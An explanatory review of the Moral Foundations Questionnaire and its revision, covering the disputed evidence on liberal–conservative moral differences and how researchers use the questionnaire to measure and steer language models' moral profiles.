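# The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, its revision and its disputed foundations as targets for steering language models

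## What does the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measure, and how can it define a steering target?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a psychological survey that scores how strongly a person endorses several kinds of moral concern, including care for the vulnerable, loyalty to a group and respect for authority. It comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions and that cultures build different moralities on top of them. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented the original version, which has 30 items and five scales. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a revision, the MFQ-2, and named the original MFQ-1.

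Researchers now also give the questionnaire to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some want to describe the moral outlook a model's answers express. Others want to change that outlook, for example so that the model answers like an American conservative or a typical Norwegian, and use the questionnaire to check whether the change worked. Changing a model's output in a chosen direction is called steering, and the scores the change is meant to produce are the steering target.

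### Where the foundations come from

The theory began with *Intuitive ethics*, an essay in which Haidt and Joseph (2004) asked which moral intuitions the human mind comes prepared to develop. Moral intuitions are quick feelings of approval or disapproval that arise without conscious reasoning. Their method was fairly informal. They counted how many of five works (two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ, and one on other primates) mentioned each kind of social situation. All five mentioned suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. Haidt and Joseph then added purity, mostly on the strength of research on disgust, because many societies have moral rules about food, sex and the handling of corpses.

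The 2004 essay lists four foundations and mentions a module for the "ingroup" only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth. Atari and colleagues credit the essay with five, but the fifth joined the list only in later papers, including Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009).

The five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care means protecting others from suffering, and hurting a defenceless animal violates it. Fairness covers justice, rights and honest exchange, and denying someone their rights violates it. Loyalty means standing by one's own group, and the typical violation is betrayal. Authority means respect for rank and tradition, as when a soldier obeys an order he disagrees with because he thinks it his duty. Purity concerns the body and what defiles it. Haidt and Joseph mention that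 American students who hear a story about people eating their dead pet dog feel disgust and disapproval but struggle to explain why.

Graham and colleagues sorted the five foundations into two groups in their 2009 paper. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals and their rights. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. The split reflects two ways a society can restrain selfishness, by teaching people to respect each other's rights or by strengthening the institutions they belong to.

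### How the MFQ-1 works

The questionnaire has two parts, each with 15 scored items, three per foundation. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One loyalty item is "Whether or not someone did something to betray his or her group". In the second part, they rate their agreement with moral judgments, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

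Each foundation therefore has six items, and the usual score is their average, from 0 to 5. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's self-scorable *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) instead adds up the six answers, which gives a score from 0 to 30. Other studies number the answers from 1 to 6, so a score of 20 can be high or middling depending on the study.

The questionnaire includes two unscored items to catch people who are not paying attention. One is about whether being good at math bears on right and wrong, and the other is about whether it is better to do good than to do bad. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave a Norwegian translation of the MFQ-1 to six models and found that three failed this check. Those three still had averages close to those of Norwegian respondents, because their answers were nearly constant around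 the upper middle of the scale, where the respondents' averages also fall.

The scores measure endorsement as respondents report it. In 2009, Graham and colleagues treated relevance ratings as people's theories of their own moral judgment, which may differ from how they judge actual cases. But Atari and colleagues review evidence that care scores correlate with empathy and generosity, loyalty scores with worry about national security, and purity scores with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. All of this evidence comes from humans, so separate tests are needed to find out whether a model's care score correlates with anything else in its behaviour.

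### A profile as a point in space

A respondent's moral profile is their five scores in a fixed order (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity). The profile is a point in a five-dimensional space, with each axis running from 0 to 5. A group's profile is the average of its members' profiles.

The self-scorable form gives average sums for politically moderate Americans, and Andersen and Dichas report sums for 1,282 Norwegians who took the translated MFQ-1 in 2021. The Norwegian answers ran from 1 to 6, so the sums look much higher than the American ones. Dividing the American sums by six, and the Norwegian sums by six and then subtracting one, puts both on the same 0–5 scale:

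| Foundation | US moderates, sum (0–30) | US moderates, average (0–5) | Norwegians, sum (6–36) | Norwegians, average (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.2 | 3.37 | 26.7 | 3.45 |
| Fairness | 20.5 | 3.42 | 27.0 | 3.50 |
| Loyalty | 16.0 | 2.67 | 21.6 | 2.60 |
| Authority | 16.5 | 2.75 | 22.0 | 2.67 |
| Purity | 12.6 | 2.10 | 20.0 | 2.33 |

After the conversion, the two groups differ by at most a quarter of a point on any coordinate, but this closeness is somewhat suspect. Atari and colleagues cite work in which Iranians and Americans responded to the MFQ-1 items in such different patterns that their raw scores were not comparable, and a Norwegian translation could have a milder version of the same problem.

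Researchers often compress the five coordinates into two. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of relations between social groups, averages care and fairness into an individualizing score and the other three into a binding score. For the American moderates, this gives 3.39 and 2.51. The compression loses information because someone high on loyalty and low on purity can get the same binding score as someone with the reverse pattern.

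### Aiming at a point or along a direction

A steering target can be a point. The researcher picks a profile, usually the average of some human group, and counts the steering as successful if the model's profile ends up near it. "Near" needs a definition. The obvious one is straight-line distance, which treats all axes alike. Andersen and Dichas use the squared Mahalanobis distance instead,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

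where x is the model's profile, μ the average human profile, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much people vary on each foundation and which foundations rise and fall together. The effect is to charge less for differences of a kind that is common among people.

The correlation between two scales can change which of two models counts as closer to the average person. In the Norwegian sample, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.67. On these two scales alone, a model one standard deviation above the human average on loyalty and exactly average on authority has a squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) of about 1.8. A model one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of about 1.2. The second model is further from the average person by straight-line distance but closer by Mahalanobis distance, because people who score high on loyalty tend to score high on authority as well.

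The other kind of target is a direction, such as raising loyalty or raising the binding foundations relative to the individualizing ones. If u is a unit vector in the desired direction, the researcher measures progress as the dot product u · (x_after − x_before) and counts any remaining change as a side effect. For "more loyalty", u is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so a rise in authority would be a side effect even if the two go together in most humans.

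These two kinds of target require different changes in the same model. Before steering, Google's Gemma 4 scored about a point above the Norwegians on both care and fairness, on the 0–5 scale, and close to them on the other foundations. To match the Norwegian average, those two scores would have to fall. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was also about 1.1 points too high on purity, so the same point target requires different changes in the two models. A direction specifies the same change for every model but sets no stopping point, and a model steered far enough along it will move past the scores of every human group.

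### Three ways to move a model

The researcher first needs the model's own profile. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave a model each MFQ-1 item ten times, in separate queries, and averaged the ratings. Andersen and Dichas asked each item once and scored it as the average of the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

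The simplest way to change the profile is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described kind of person. Costa and colleagues told models they were role-playing a persona, then gave them a short description of it and a questionnaire item. Across 100 personas, the average profile moved in many directions. One persona raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered nearly everything. Andersen and Dichas wrote prompts for both kinds of target, a direction and a point. Their "binding" persona, which gives a direction, believes in shared values and order and puts the community before individual wishes. Another persona is an adult Norwegian, living in a Nordic welfare society, who has been picked at random for a survey. The target is a point, the Norwegian average, though the prompt contains none of the Norwegian scores.

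Activation steering changes the model's internal state and leaves the prompt alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded these while models read about 200 short scenarios per foundation, which they had expanded from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of descriptions of wrongdoing each written to violate one foundation. They averaged the activations for one foundation, subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, and took the difference as that foundation's vector v. At answering time they replaced the activation h with

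h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push and its sign. A positive α should strengthen the foundation in the answers and a negative α should weaken it.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on chosen examples, so the effect lasts without a special prompt or added vector. It has been the least common of the three methods in work on moral foundations. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models (2026)* fine-tunes models with foundation labels, but it does so to teach them to recognise and repair faulty moral replies rather than to match a profile.

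Prompting changes the input text, activation steering changes a vector with thousands of entries, and fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. None of them directly adjusts a score on the questionnaire. A steering vector labeled "loyalty" may change the loyalty score, the authority score, or all five, and the only way to find out which scores change is to give the steered model the questionnaire.

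### Where the conservative target comes from

Graham and colleagues proposed in 2009 that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives use all the foundations about equally. Steering targets usually come from this asymmetry claim, which they called the "moral foundations hypothesis". It suggests that a conservative target could be either a point, with roughly equal scores on every foundation, or a direction, with binding scores (loyalty, authority and sanctity) rising relative to individualizing ones (care and fairness). Both targets assume that the MFQ-1 divides morality into the right foundations and that these correspond to political differences. Psychologists have disputed or revised both assumptions.

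In the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues split the fairness axis into equality, the concern for equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that rewards match merit or contribution. A single MFQ-1 fairness score cannot be converted into a position on those two axes, since a person may care about either without the other. The same mismatch appears in steering work by Yu and colleagues, who built one fairness vector but measured its effects with the MFQ-2, which has no single fairness scale.

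Researchers also disagree about how many axes there are. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models of the MFQ-1 on 2,271 people and found that none fitted the answers adequately. Their own model has seven foundations, with loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country and purity separate from sanctity. Other researchers add liberty, a proposed foundation about resisting domination and restraint. Neither version of the questionnaire has a liberty scale. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* supplements the MFQ-1 with nine liberty items, and *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models (2025)* compares models with Americans on six foundations, including liberty. Those six differ from the MFQ-2's six, so two studies can both report six foundations but have only four or five in common.

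Graham and colleagues expected the individualizing and binding groups of foundations to separate left from right mainly in the United States. They named as exceptions socialist movements that put the group above the individual, and libertarians and free-market conservatives who prize individual liberty. A developer who wants a "conservative" model therefore has to choose which conservatives to copy before setting a target profile.

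## Do conservatives draw on more moral foundations than liberals?

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that conservatives draw on more moral foundations than liberals. In the United States, conservatives score higher on average than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and usually a little lower on care and fairness. The evidence that conservatives weight all five foundations equally is much weaker, and there is very little evidence that liberals lack the loyalty, authority and purity foundations. These three claims imply different steering targets, though writers often treat them as one finding.

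### The four studies of 2009

Graham and colleagues tested the claim in 2009 with four kinds of evidence. The studies came before the MFQ-1 was finished, though many of their items later went into it.

In the first study, 1,613 adults registered on the research website Project Implicit rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral decisions. The sample included 902 liberals, 366 moderates and only 264 conservatives. With age, gender, education and income held constant, more liberal participants rated care and fairness higher, and more conservative participants rated loyalty, authority and purity higher. The standardized coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 in size and averaged 0.25, so people one standard deviation apart in political orientation would differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation on a typical foundation. The pattern was similar among Americans, Britons and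 a mixed group from other countries.

In the second study, 2,212 people in the United States responded to the relevance items and a set of moral statements, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". In the third, 8,193 visitors to YourMorals.org, a survey site run by the theory's own researchers, said how much money they would want to do various unpleasant things, like kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. The answers ranged from nothing to "never for any amount of money". The table gives the standardized coefficients for political identity, where a positive number means conservatives scored higher.

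| Foundation | Relevance ratings, second study | Agreement with statements, second study | Price for a violation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The gap on loyalty is six times as large for the statements as for the relevance ratings, from the same pool of people. Part of the reason is statistical. The coefficients describe latent variables, which are estimates of the underlying concern with measurement error removed. The four loyalty statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.24, which means that people who agreed with one were not much more likely to agree with the others. A rough conversion to ordinary averages multiplies the coefficient by the square root of alpha, which gives

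0.67 × √0.24 ≈ 0.33

for loyalty, and about 0.5 for authority and purity. Steering researchers compare ordinary averages, so the smaller figures are the better guide for them.

Contrary to the prediction, conservatives in the third study wanted slightly more money than liberals to violate care and fairness, once the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives dislike trading any moral rule for money, which would have raised their scores on every foundation. They may well be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study did not measure this reluctance separately. The study therefore does not support the claim that liberals care more about care and fairness.

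The fourth study counted words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, using a list of 295 words and word stems. Graham and colleagues had first tried party convention speeches, but these were too full of policy proposals and appeals to the political centre. Unitarian ministers used more care and fairness words, and Baptist ministers used more authority and purity words. Contrary to the prediction, loyalty words were more common in the Unitarian sermons (0.52% of the text) than in the Baptist ones (0.22%). Raters then read 3,281 uses of the 23 words that differed most between the churches, without knowing which church each passage came from. Their ratings reversed the loyalty result, because the Unitarians often used words like "group" and "individual" when arguing against group solidarity.

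### Higher scores, equal weights and missing foundations

The best-supported reading of the 2009 work is that conservatives score higher than liberals on the binding foundations. All three survey studies show this, and so does the sermon study once raters take the context into account.

The claim that conservatives weight the foundations equally is harder to support. Graham and colleagues wrote only that conservatives use the foundations "more equally" than liberals do. In the second study, mainly strong conservatives gave the individualizing and binding foundations about the same weight. Across the whole sample, people rated the individualizing foundations higher.

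Even identical averages would not show equal weights, because a foundation's average depends on which items the researchers happened to write. Suppose the average score of group g on foundation f is

S(g, f) = M(g, f) + K(f),

where M is the group's real concern and K is how easy the items for that foundation are to endorse. When a researcher compares liberals and conservatives on purity, K cancels out. When the researcher compares conservatives' purity score with their care score, the difference between the two K values remains, and nobody knows how large it is. In the third study, for example, the fairness items ranged from throwing out a box of ballots to refusing to help a friend move house. More items like the second would have lowered everyone's fairness score without changing anyone's morality.

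Researchers can study people's moral priorities by subtracting each person's average score from their five foundation scores, which psychologists call ipsatizing. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a study that did this and found that liberals put care and fairness first, while conservatives put loyalty, authority and purity first. If that is right, conservatives don't weight the foundations equally either, and equal scores on all five would be the wrong target for steering a model toward conservative views.

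These relative scores can be misleading, though. Suppose a liberal scores 4 on care and fairness and 2 on everything else, while a conservative scores 3 throughout. After subtracting each person's own mean, the liberal has −0.8 on each binding foundation and the conservative has 0. The conservative looks more "binding" but ranks no foundation above another. Ipsatizing also doesn't remove differences in item difficulty. Matias Kivikangas, a psychologist who has reviewed the literature, reaches a different ranking in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He writes that people in almost all political groups agree that morality is above all about not harming others.

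The claim that liberals lack some foundations comes from the theory's early, bolder statements. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) wrote that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". They calculated that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth for conservatives, which assumes that each side gives equal weight to every foundation it uses. On his homepage, Haidt describes liberals as trying to build a morality "using only" care and fairness.

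The 2009 data do not fit the claim that conservatives draw on more moral foundations than liberals. Liberals rated the binding foundations lower than conservatives did, but on average they did not call them irrelevant, and Graham and colleagues described the differences as "neither binary nor absolute". The claim is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which holds that everyone is born with a first draft of all five foundations. *Warning Bell* (2012), a manuscript with Graham as corresponding author, argues that liberals respond to group morality implicitly and then reject it explicitly. If so, their low binding scores reflect what they endorse after some reflection, and they may still have the underlying intuitions.

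### The gaps in larger and less political samples

The 2009 participants were volunteers. Visitors to YourMorals.org had chosen a site about morality and then picked that survey from a list of 15 to 20. Graham and colleagues warned that their averages and slopes might not hold for the American public, although they cited an early report of the same pattern in a nationally representative sample.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the relevance ratings with almost 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which laboratories around the world ran the same set of replications. Conservatives again rated the binding foundations as more relevant, but the correlation with political position was about 0.14, compared with about 0.25 in the original data. To see what this means, imagine drawing two people at random. If both variables follow a normal distribution, the chance that the more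 conservative person has the higher binding score is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

or about 58% for the original correlation and 54% for the replication. Picking at random would give 50%.

The largest review, *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021), found the same basic pattern. It combined studies that had used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and asked participants to place themselves politically, with 33,804 participants from independent samples. It analysed the much larger YourMorals.org data separately and found the same pattern there, but with larger gaps between liberals and conservatives. Kivikangas suggests in his SPSP article that visitors to the site were unusually interested in politics. Liberals and conservatives with less interest in politics differed less, and among uninterested Black and Hispanic respondents, they did not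 differ at all.

Results also depend on how the political scale is labelled. Kivikangas writes that outside the United States, "liberal–conservative" tends to track social issues and is associated with differences on loyalty, authority and purity, while "left–right" tends to track economic issues and is associated with differences on care and fairness. Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja used both labels with a representative Finnish sample and found that self-described conservatives scored higher on the binding foundations, but conservatism had practically no relationship with care or fairness. A steering target based on Finnish "conservatives" would therefore differ from one based on the Finnish "right wing".

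Castilla-Estévez's *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* pooled 46 studies with 96,851 participants and found average effects similar to those in the 2021 review, so the American pattern does appear elsewhere on average. But an average can hide large differences between countries, and the 2021 review had only a few samples from places like Latvia and Chile, and none from China, India or any African country.

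People also overestimate the gap. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans fill out the questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Participants got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size, even when describing their own side. A person or model asked to answer as a typical conservative may exaggerate in the same way.

### Moral language

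The sermon study has held up much less well than the surveys. *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (Frimer, 2019) reports two larger replications with religious texts and six extensions covering politics, the media and organizations. On average, 30% of the original results replicated, and the effects were about 38 times smaller than in 2009. When Frimer pooled the data, conservatives used slightly more authority words (a correlation of 0.05) and more purity words (0.14), but slightly fewer loyalty words (−0.08). Liberals and conservatives hardly differed in their use of care and fairness words.

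Politicians show no consistent pattern either. Sterling and Jost (2017) studied four months of Twitter posts and found that the more liberal members of Congress used more language from every foundation except authority. *Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) covers 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress from 2019 to 2023. Democrats and Republicans used much the same kinds of moral language, but applied them to different issues.

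Word counts don't show how a speaker is using a word. Someone who says "authority" may be attacking it, as the Unitarian ministers sometimes were. Defenders of the asymmetry claim can raise this against the replications, but it weakens the original word counts just as much. The sermon study also compared the most liberal major denomination with the most conservative one, and its second step used only the words that had already shown the largest differences. Both choices make large effects more likely. The survey results are now the main support for the asymmetry claim.

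### Does the list leave out a liberal concern for the group?

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2013) argued in *Surveying the Moral Landscape* that moral foundations theory makes liberals look like individualists because its list contains only conservative forms of group morality. They sorted moral concerns by whether they apply to oneself, another person or the group, and by whether they restrain people from doing harm or encourage them to do good. They called the restraining group concerns "social order", which covers loyalty, authority and purity, and the encouraging ones "social justice", a community's duty to look after all its members. The original theory has no separate foundation for that duty.

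In two studies published in 2016 as *Social Justice and Social Order*, Janoff-Bulman and Carnes asked people how strongly they endorsed each kind of concern. Liberals and conservatives did not differ on concerns about oneself or other individuals, but in group morality liberals favoured social justice and conservatives favoured social order. These results contradict the claim that only conservatives have a morality that binds people into groups.

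Graham replied to the 2013 article in a commentary in the same journal, *Mapping the Moral Maps*, and asked for tests in which the rival lists make different predictions. The 2016 studies partly do this, but an item that mentions only helping the poor can't separate two possible motives. Someone who wants the community to provide for the poor may see this as a duty of the group, or may simply care about many poor individuals and want them treated fairly, which the original theory would count as care and fairness. The equality scale in the MFQ-2 covers some of what Janoff-Bulman and Carnes had in mind, though its items concern equal shares more than duties to a community.

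If they are right, "binding versus individualizing" is a poor name for the direction from left to right. The scores might not change, but a researcher who raised a model's binding score could claim only to have moved it toward one kind of group morality, not to have made it more group-minded in general.

### Authoritarianism and social dominance

Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014), in *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory*, accept that liberals and conservatives score differently but explain the gaps with two older measures. Right-wing authoritarianism is a tendency to submit to established authorities, follow convention and support punishing those who break it. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to stand above others. They found that authoritarianism accounted for conservatives' higher binding scores, and that liberals' lower social dominance accounted for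 their higher scores on care and fairness. People with higher binding scores also tended to be more hostile toward other groups and more supportive of discrimination. Kugler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should hesitate to call such preferences moral.

The statistical result doesn't establish that authoritarianism is more basic than the binding foundations. Questionnaires for authoritarianism cover obedience, tradition and moral decline, which are close to what the authority and purity scales cover. Controlling for authoritarianism therefore removes part of what the binding scales are meant to measure, so the gap between liberals and conservatives would shrink whichever concept was more basic. The data also came from single surveys, so they can't show that authoritarianism comes first.

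The binding foundations also face a separate moral objection. Graham and colleagues conceded in 2009 that these foundations "can certainly motivate horrific behavior", and they noted that psychologists had mostly studied group loyalty as a source of racism and obedience as a source of fascism. They added that fairness can also lead to harm, since reciprocity drives blood feuds. In their view, a complete moral psychology should cover whatever liberals or conservatives themselves regard as moral. This seems right for a descriptive questionnaire, but it means that a high score is not evidence of good character in a person or a model.

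### Is it all perceived harm?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein reject the idea of separate foundations. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. A conservative who condemns flag-burning and a liberal who condemns pollution both see a victim but disagree about who it is. In *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015), Schein and Gray reported that harm came to mind more easily than other moral content for both liberals and conservatives, and that it overlapped with violations of loyalty and purity. If they are right, liberals and conservatives both base their moral judgments on harm, so conservatives don't draw on more foundations.

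Koleva and Haidt had already criticized an earlier version of the theory in a 2012 commentary, arguing that it made morality simpler than the facts allow. One problem is that "harm" has to include harm to souls, nations and traditions. The broader the definition, the harder it is to find an act that people condemn without seeing harm in it, and the less the theory rules out. Another problem is that people may judge an act to be wrong first and look for a victim afterward, in which case perceived harm would correlate with judgments of wrongness in every survey without explaining them.

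A version of the harm theory published in 2026 partly addresses this by measuring and manipulating whom people assume to be vulnerable. It groups possible victims into the environment, the powerful, the divine and "the othered", meaning groups that society treats as outsiders. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and groups that oppress them, while conservatives tend to see vulnerability as individual and more evenly spread. In experiments, changing these assumptions changed people's moral judgments, which shows that the assumptions can affect judgments and are not just correlated with them. The experiments do not show that the assumptions account for all the differences on the questionnaire, and someone could still hold that loyalty matters for its own sake.

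A steered model can match a group's five average scores whatever mental process produced those scores in people. Whether the harm theory is right matters more if the researcher also expects a model with a high purity score to judge new cases as people with high scores do, because the harm theory and the foundations theory can predict different judgments.

### Whose authority, and which sacred things?

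A question about obeying an army officer measures both respect for authority and feelings about the army. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group*, Voelkel and Brandt (2019) changed the groups named in questionnaire items and found that the gap between liberals and conservatives changed with the group. Part of what looks like a difference in values therefore comes from each side's sympathy for its own groups.

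Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014) found something similar for obedience, and in their title they describe conservatives' affinity for authority as "loyal, not blind". Conservatives were more favourable than liberals toward obeying authorities that people associate with conservatism, such as military officers, while liberals were more favourable toward obeying authorities such as environmentalists. The two groups mostly agreed about politically neutral authorities such as office managers.

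Frimer later wrote *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too* (2015) with Caitlin Tell and Haidt himself. Their example was Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia that climbers had defaced with metal bolts. Liberals condemned this as a kind of desecration, although it hurt nobody. Questions about chastity and disgusting acts would miss such a reaction. Graham and colleagues had allowed for it in 2009, when they wrote that some kinds of purity may matter more to liberals and some kinds of fairness more to conservatives.

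The relevance items were written to avoid obvious partisan topics, but the statements in the second study were less neutral. One authority item says that men and women each have different roles to play in society, and one fairness item lowers the score of people who agree that the fight against terrorism will require violating some people's rights. In 2009, answers to both would have followed party lines for reasons that had little to do with a general respect for authority or fairness. This may be another reason the gaps are larger for the statements than for the relevance ratings.

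Partisan content doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the relevance items name no party, leader or policy, and conservatives still rated the binding ones higher. Some respondents may supply their own examples, thinking of the police when they read "authority" and the nation when they read "group". On the present evidence, the difference in general concern is probably real, and the choice of examples probably makes it look larger.

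The same question applies to a steered model. If its authority score goes up, it may have become more deferential in general, or only to soldiers and parents. Researchers can't use the questionnaire to distinguish these unless they also vary the authority that each item names.

### Do moral foundations shape politics, or the reverse?

Moral foundations theory suggests that people's moral intuitions come before their politics. Graham and colleagues did not test this in 2009. They left open whether people acquire moral concerns after joining a political side, join a side because of their concerns, or whether something else causes both.

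Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, tested whether the foundations cause political views. If they do, people's foundation scores should stay fairly stable, changes in them should precede changes in political attitudes, and the scores should be partly heritable. They found that individual scores changed a good deal over time, that these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes, and that the scores showed little sign of heritability.

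Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) compared the two directions of influence in *Ideology Justifies Morality*. They used two panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, and a nationally representative sample. If F is a foundation score, P is political ideology, and the numbers mark the first and second survey, the logic of a panel comparison is

F₂ = aF₁ + bP₁ + error

P₂ = cP₁ + dF₁ + error.

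A large b means that ideology predicts a person's later foundation score, and a large d means that the foundation score predicts their later ideology. Hatemi and colleagues found that ideology predicted later foundation scores, but not the reverse. They concluded that people adjust their moral judgments to fit their existing politics.

Measurement error can bias this comparison. Noise in the foundation scores shrinks d toward zero. It also increases b, because ideology picks up some of the moral concern that the first score missed. Moral foundation scales are often noisier than a question on political identity, so researchers have to correct for the noise before they can trust the contrast, and that correction requires an accurate estimate of the noise. The finding on heritability is also in dispute. Zakharin and Bates reported two twin studies with about 2,000 participants in *Testing Heritability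 of Moral Foundations* (2023), and found substantial heritability using a model that separates the foundations from the error in individual items. But the foundations could be heritable and still result from political views, which are also heritable.

The panel studies are better evidence of causal direction than any single survey, and they count against the simple view that moral intuitions produce political ideology. They don't rule out some influence of moral intuitions on ideology, especially early in life, before people have a settled ideology to measure.

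### What happens when someone reframes an issue

Experiments can test part of the causal account. If conservatives care more about purity, an argument for protecting the environment should persuade them better when it focuses on pollution and contamination than on harm. Researchers call fitting an argument to the audience's values moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer (2015) reported that political arguments were more persuasive when they appealed to the audience's values, and that people rarely make such arguments without help because they argue from their own values.

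In *The Poverty of Moral Foundation Messaging*, Hawkins, Karpowitz and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting political positions in the language of different foundations did not shift support among either liberals or conservatives. This is evidence against the practical advice that researchers have drawn from the theory, but weaker evidence about the gaps in scores between liberals and conservatives. Even people who hold the values a message appeals to may not be persuaded, because they already have a firm opinion on the issue or don't notice the moral language.

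*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) offers another possible reason why reframing has failed. Most reframing studies guess people's values from their politics and then give every conservative the same kind of message, such as one about purity. Reinero and colleagues instead tested climate messages that matched the values each participant ranked highest, and they argue that reframing works when researchers don't assume the wrong values. If so, earlier attempts may have failed because researchers guessed. When correlations are as small as the one in *Many Labs 2*, knowing that someone is conservative reveals very little about their moral profile.

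People may also use moral language to judge which political side a message supports. In experiments reported in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026), liberals were less willing to share a cause they agreed with when the message used values associated with conservatives, so disagreement with the cause can't explain their reluctance. They may have disliked the values, or they may have worried about looking conservative to their friends. These explanations are hard to separate when everyone knows that conservatives are the ones who usually talk about loyalty and purity.

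## Why was the questionnaire rebuilt, and what did the new version change?

Researchers repeatedly found that the MFQ-1's care and fairness scales were unreliable, that people's answers fitted the five-foundation model poorly, and that scores from different countries were often not comparable. Atari and colleagues wrote new items to fix these problems and also divided fairness into equality and proportionality. The MFQ-2 measures care and the two kinds of fairness much more reliably, and comparisons between countries are safer for every foundation except purity. How well its six-foundation model fits depends on how strict the test is.

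### What was wrong with the MFQ-1

A scale is reliable if its score reflects a stable attitude more than random noise. Psychologists usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation of r is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The conventional minimum for alpha is 0.70. When Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-1 to 840 people in the United States and India, loyalty, authority and purity had alphas between 0.78 and 0.86, but care reached only 0.66 and fairness 0.64. An alpha of 0.64 for six items implies an average correlation of about 0.23 between items. The typical error in one person's score is √(1 − α) standard deviations, or 0.6 for fairness.

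Averaging over a large group removes most of this error, but noise also shrinks correlations. Liberals score higher on the two noisiest scales, care and fairness, so the MFQ-1 probably understated how strongly those two correlate with politics, relative to the other three foundations. Atari and colleagues partly blamed the relevance items, which lowered the consistency of the scales. Some researchers had also used the relevance half alone, as if it were the whole questionnaire.

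Poor fit was a separate problem. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying variables, or factors, and an item's factor loading measures how strongly the answer depends on a given factor. In the five-factor model of the MFQ-1, each item depends on one foundation only. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index,

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_B − df_B),

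where χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data, df is the model's degrees of freedom, M is the researcher's model and B is a baseline in which all the items are unrelated. A CFI above 0.95 conventionally counts as good and one above 0.90 as acceptable. Five factors usually fitted the MFQ-1 better than one or two did, but the fit still fell well short of these thresholds. In the United Kingdom, Harper and Rhodes (2021) failed to reproduce the five factors at all in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, and suggested that compassion and traditionalism might account for the answers instead.

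The third problem concerns measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. A person's answer to item i can be written as

answer = ν_i + λ_i F + error,

where F is the strength of the person's concern, λ_i is the item's loading, and ν_i is its intercept, which captures how easy the item is to endorse. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Without scalar invariance, one group can have a higher average than another simply because its members find an item easier to endorse. Even comparing liberals with conservatives on a single foundation assumes that the intercepts are the same for both.

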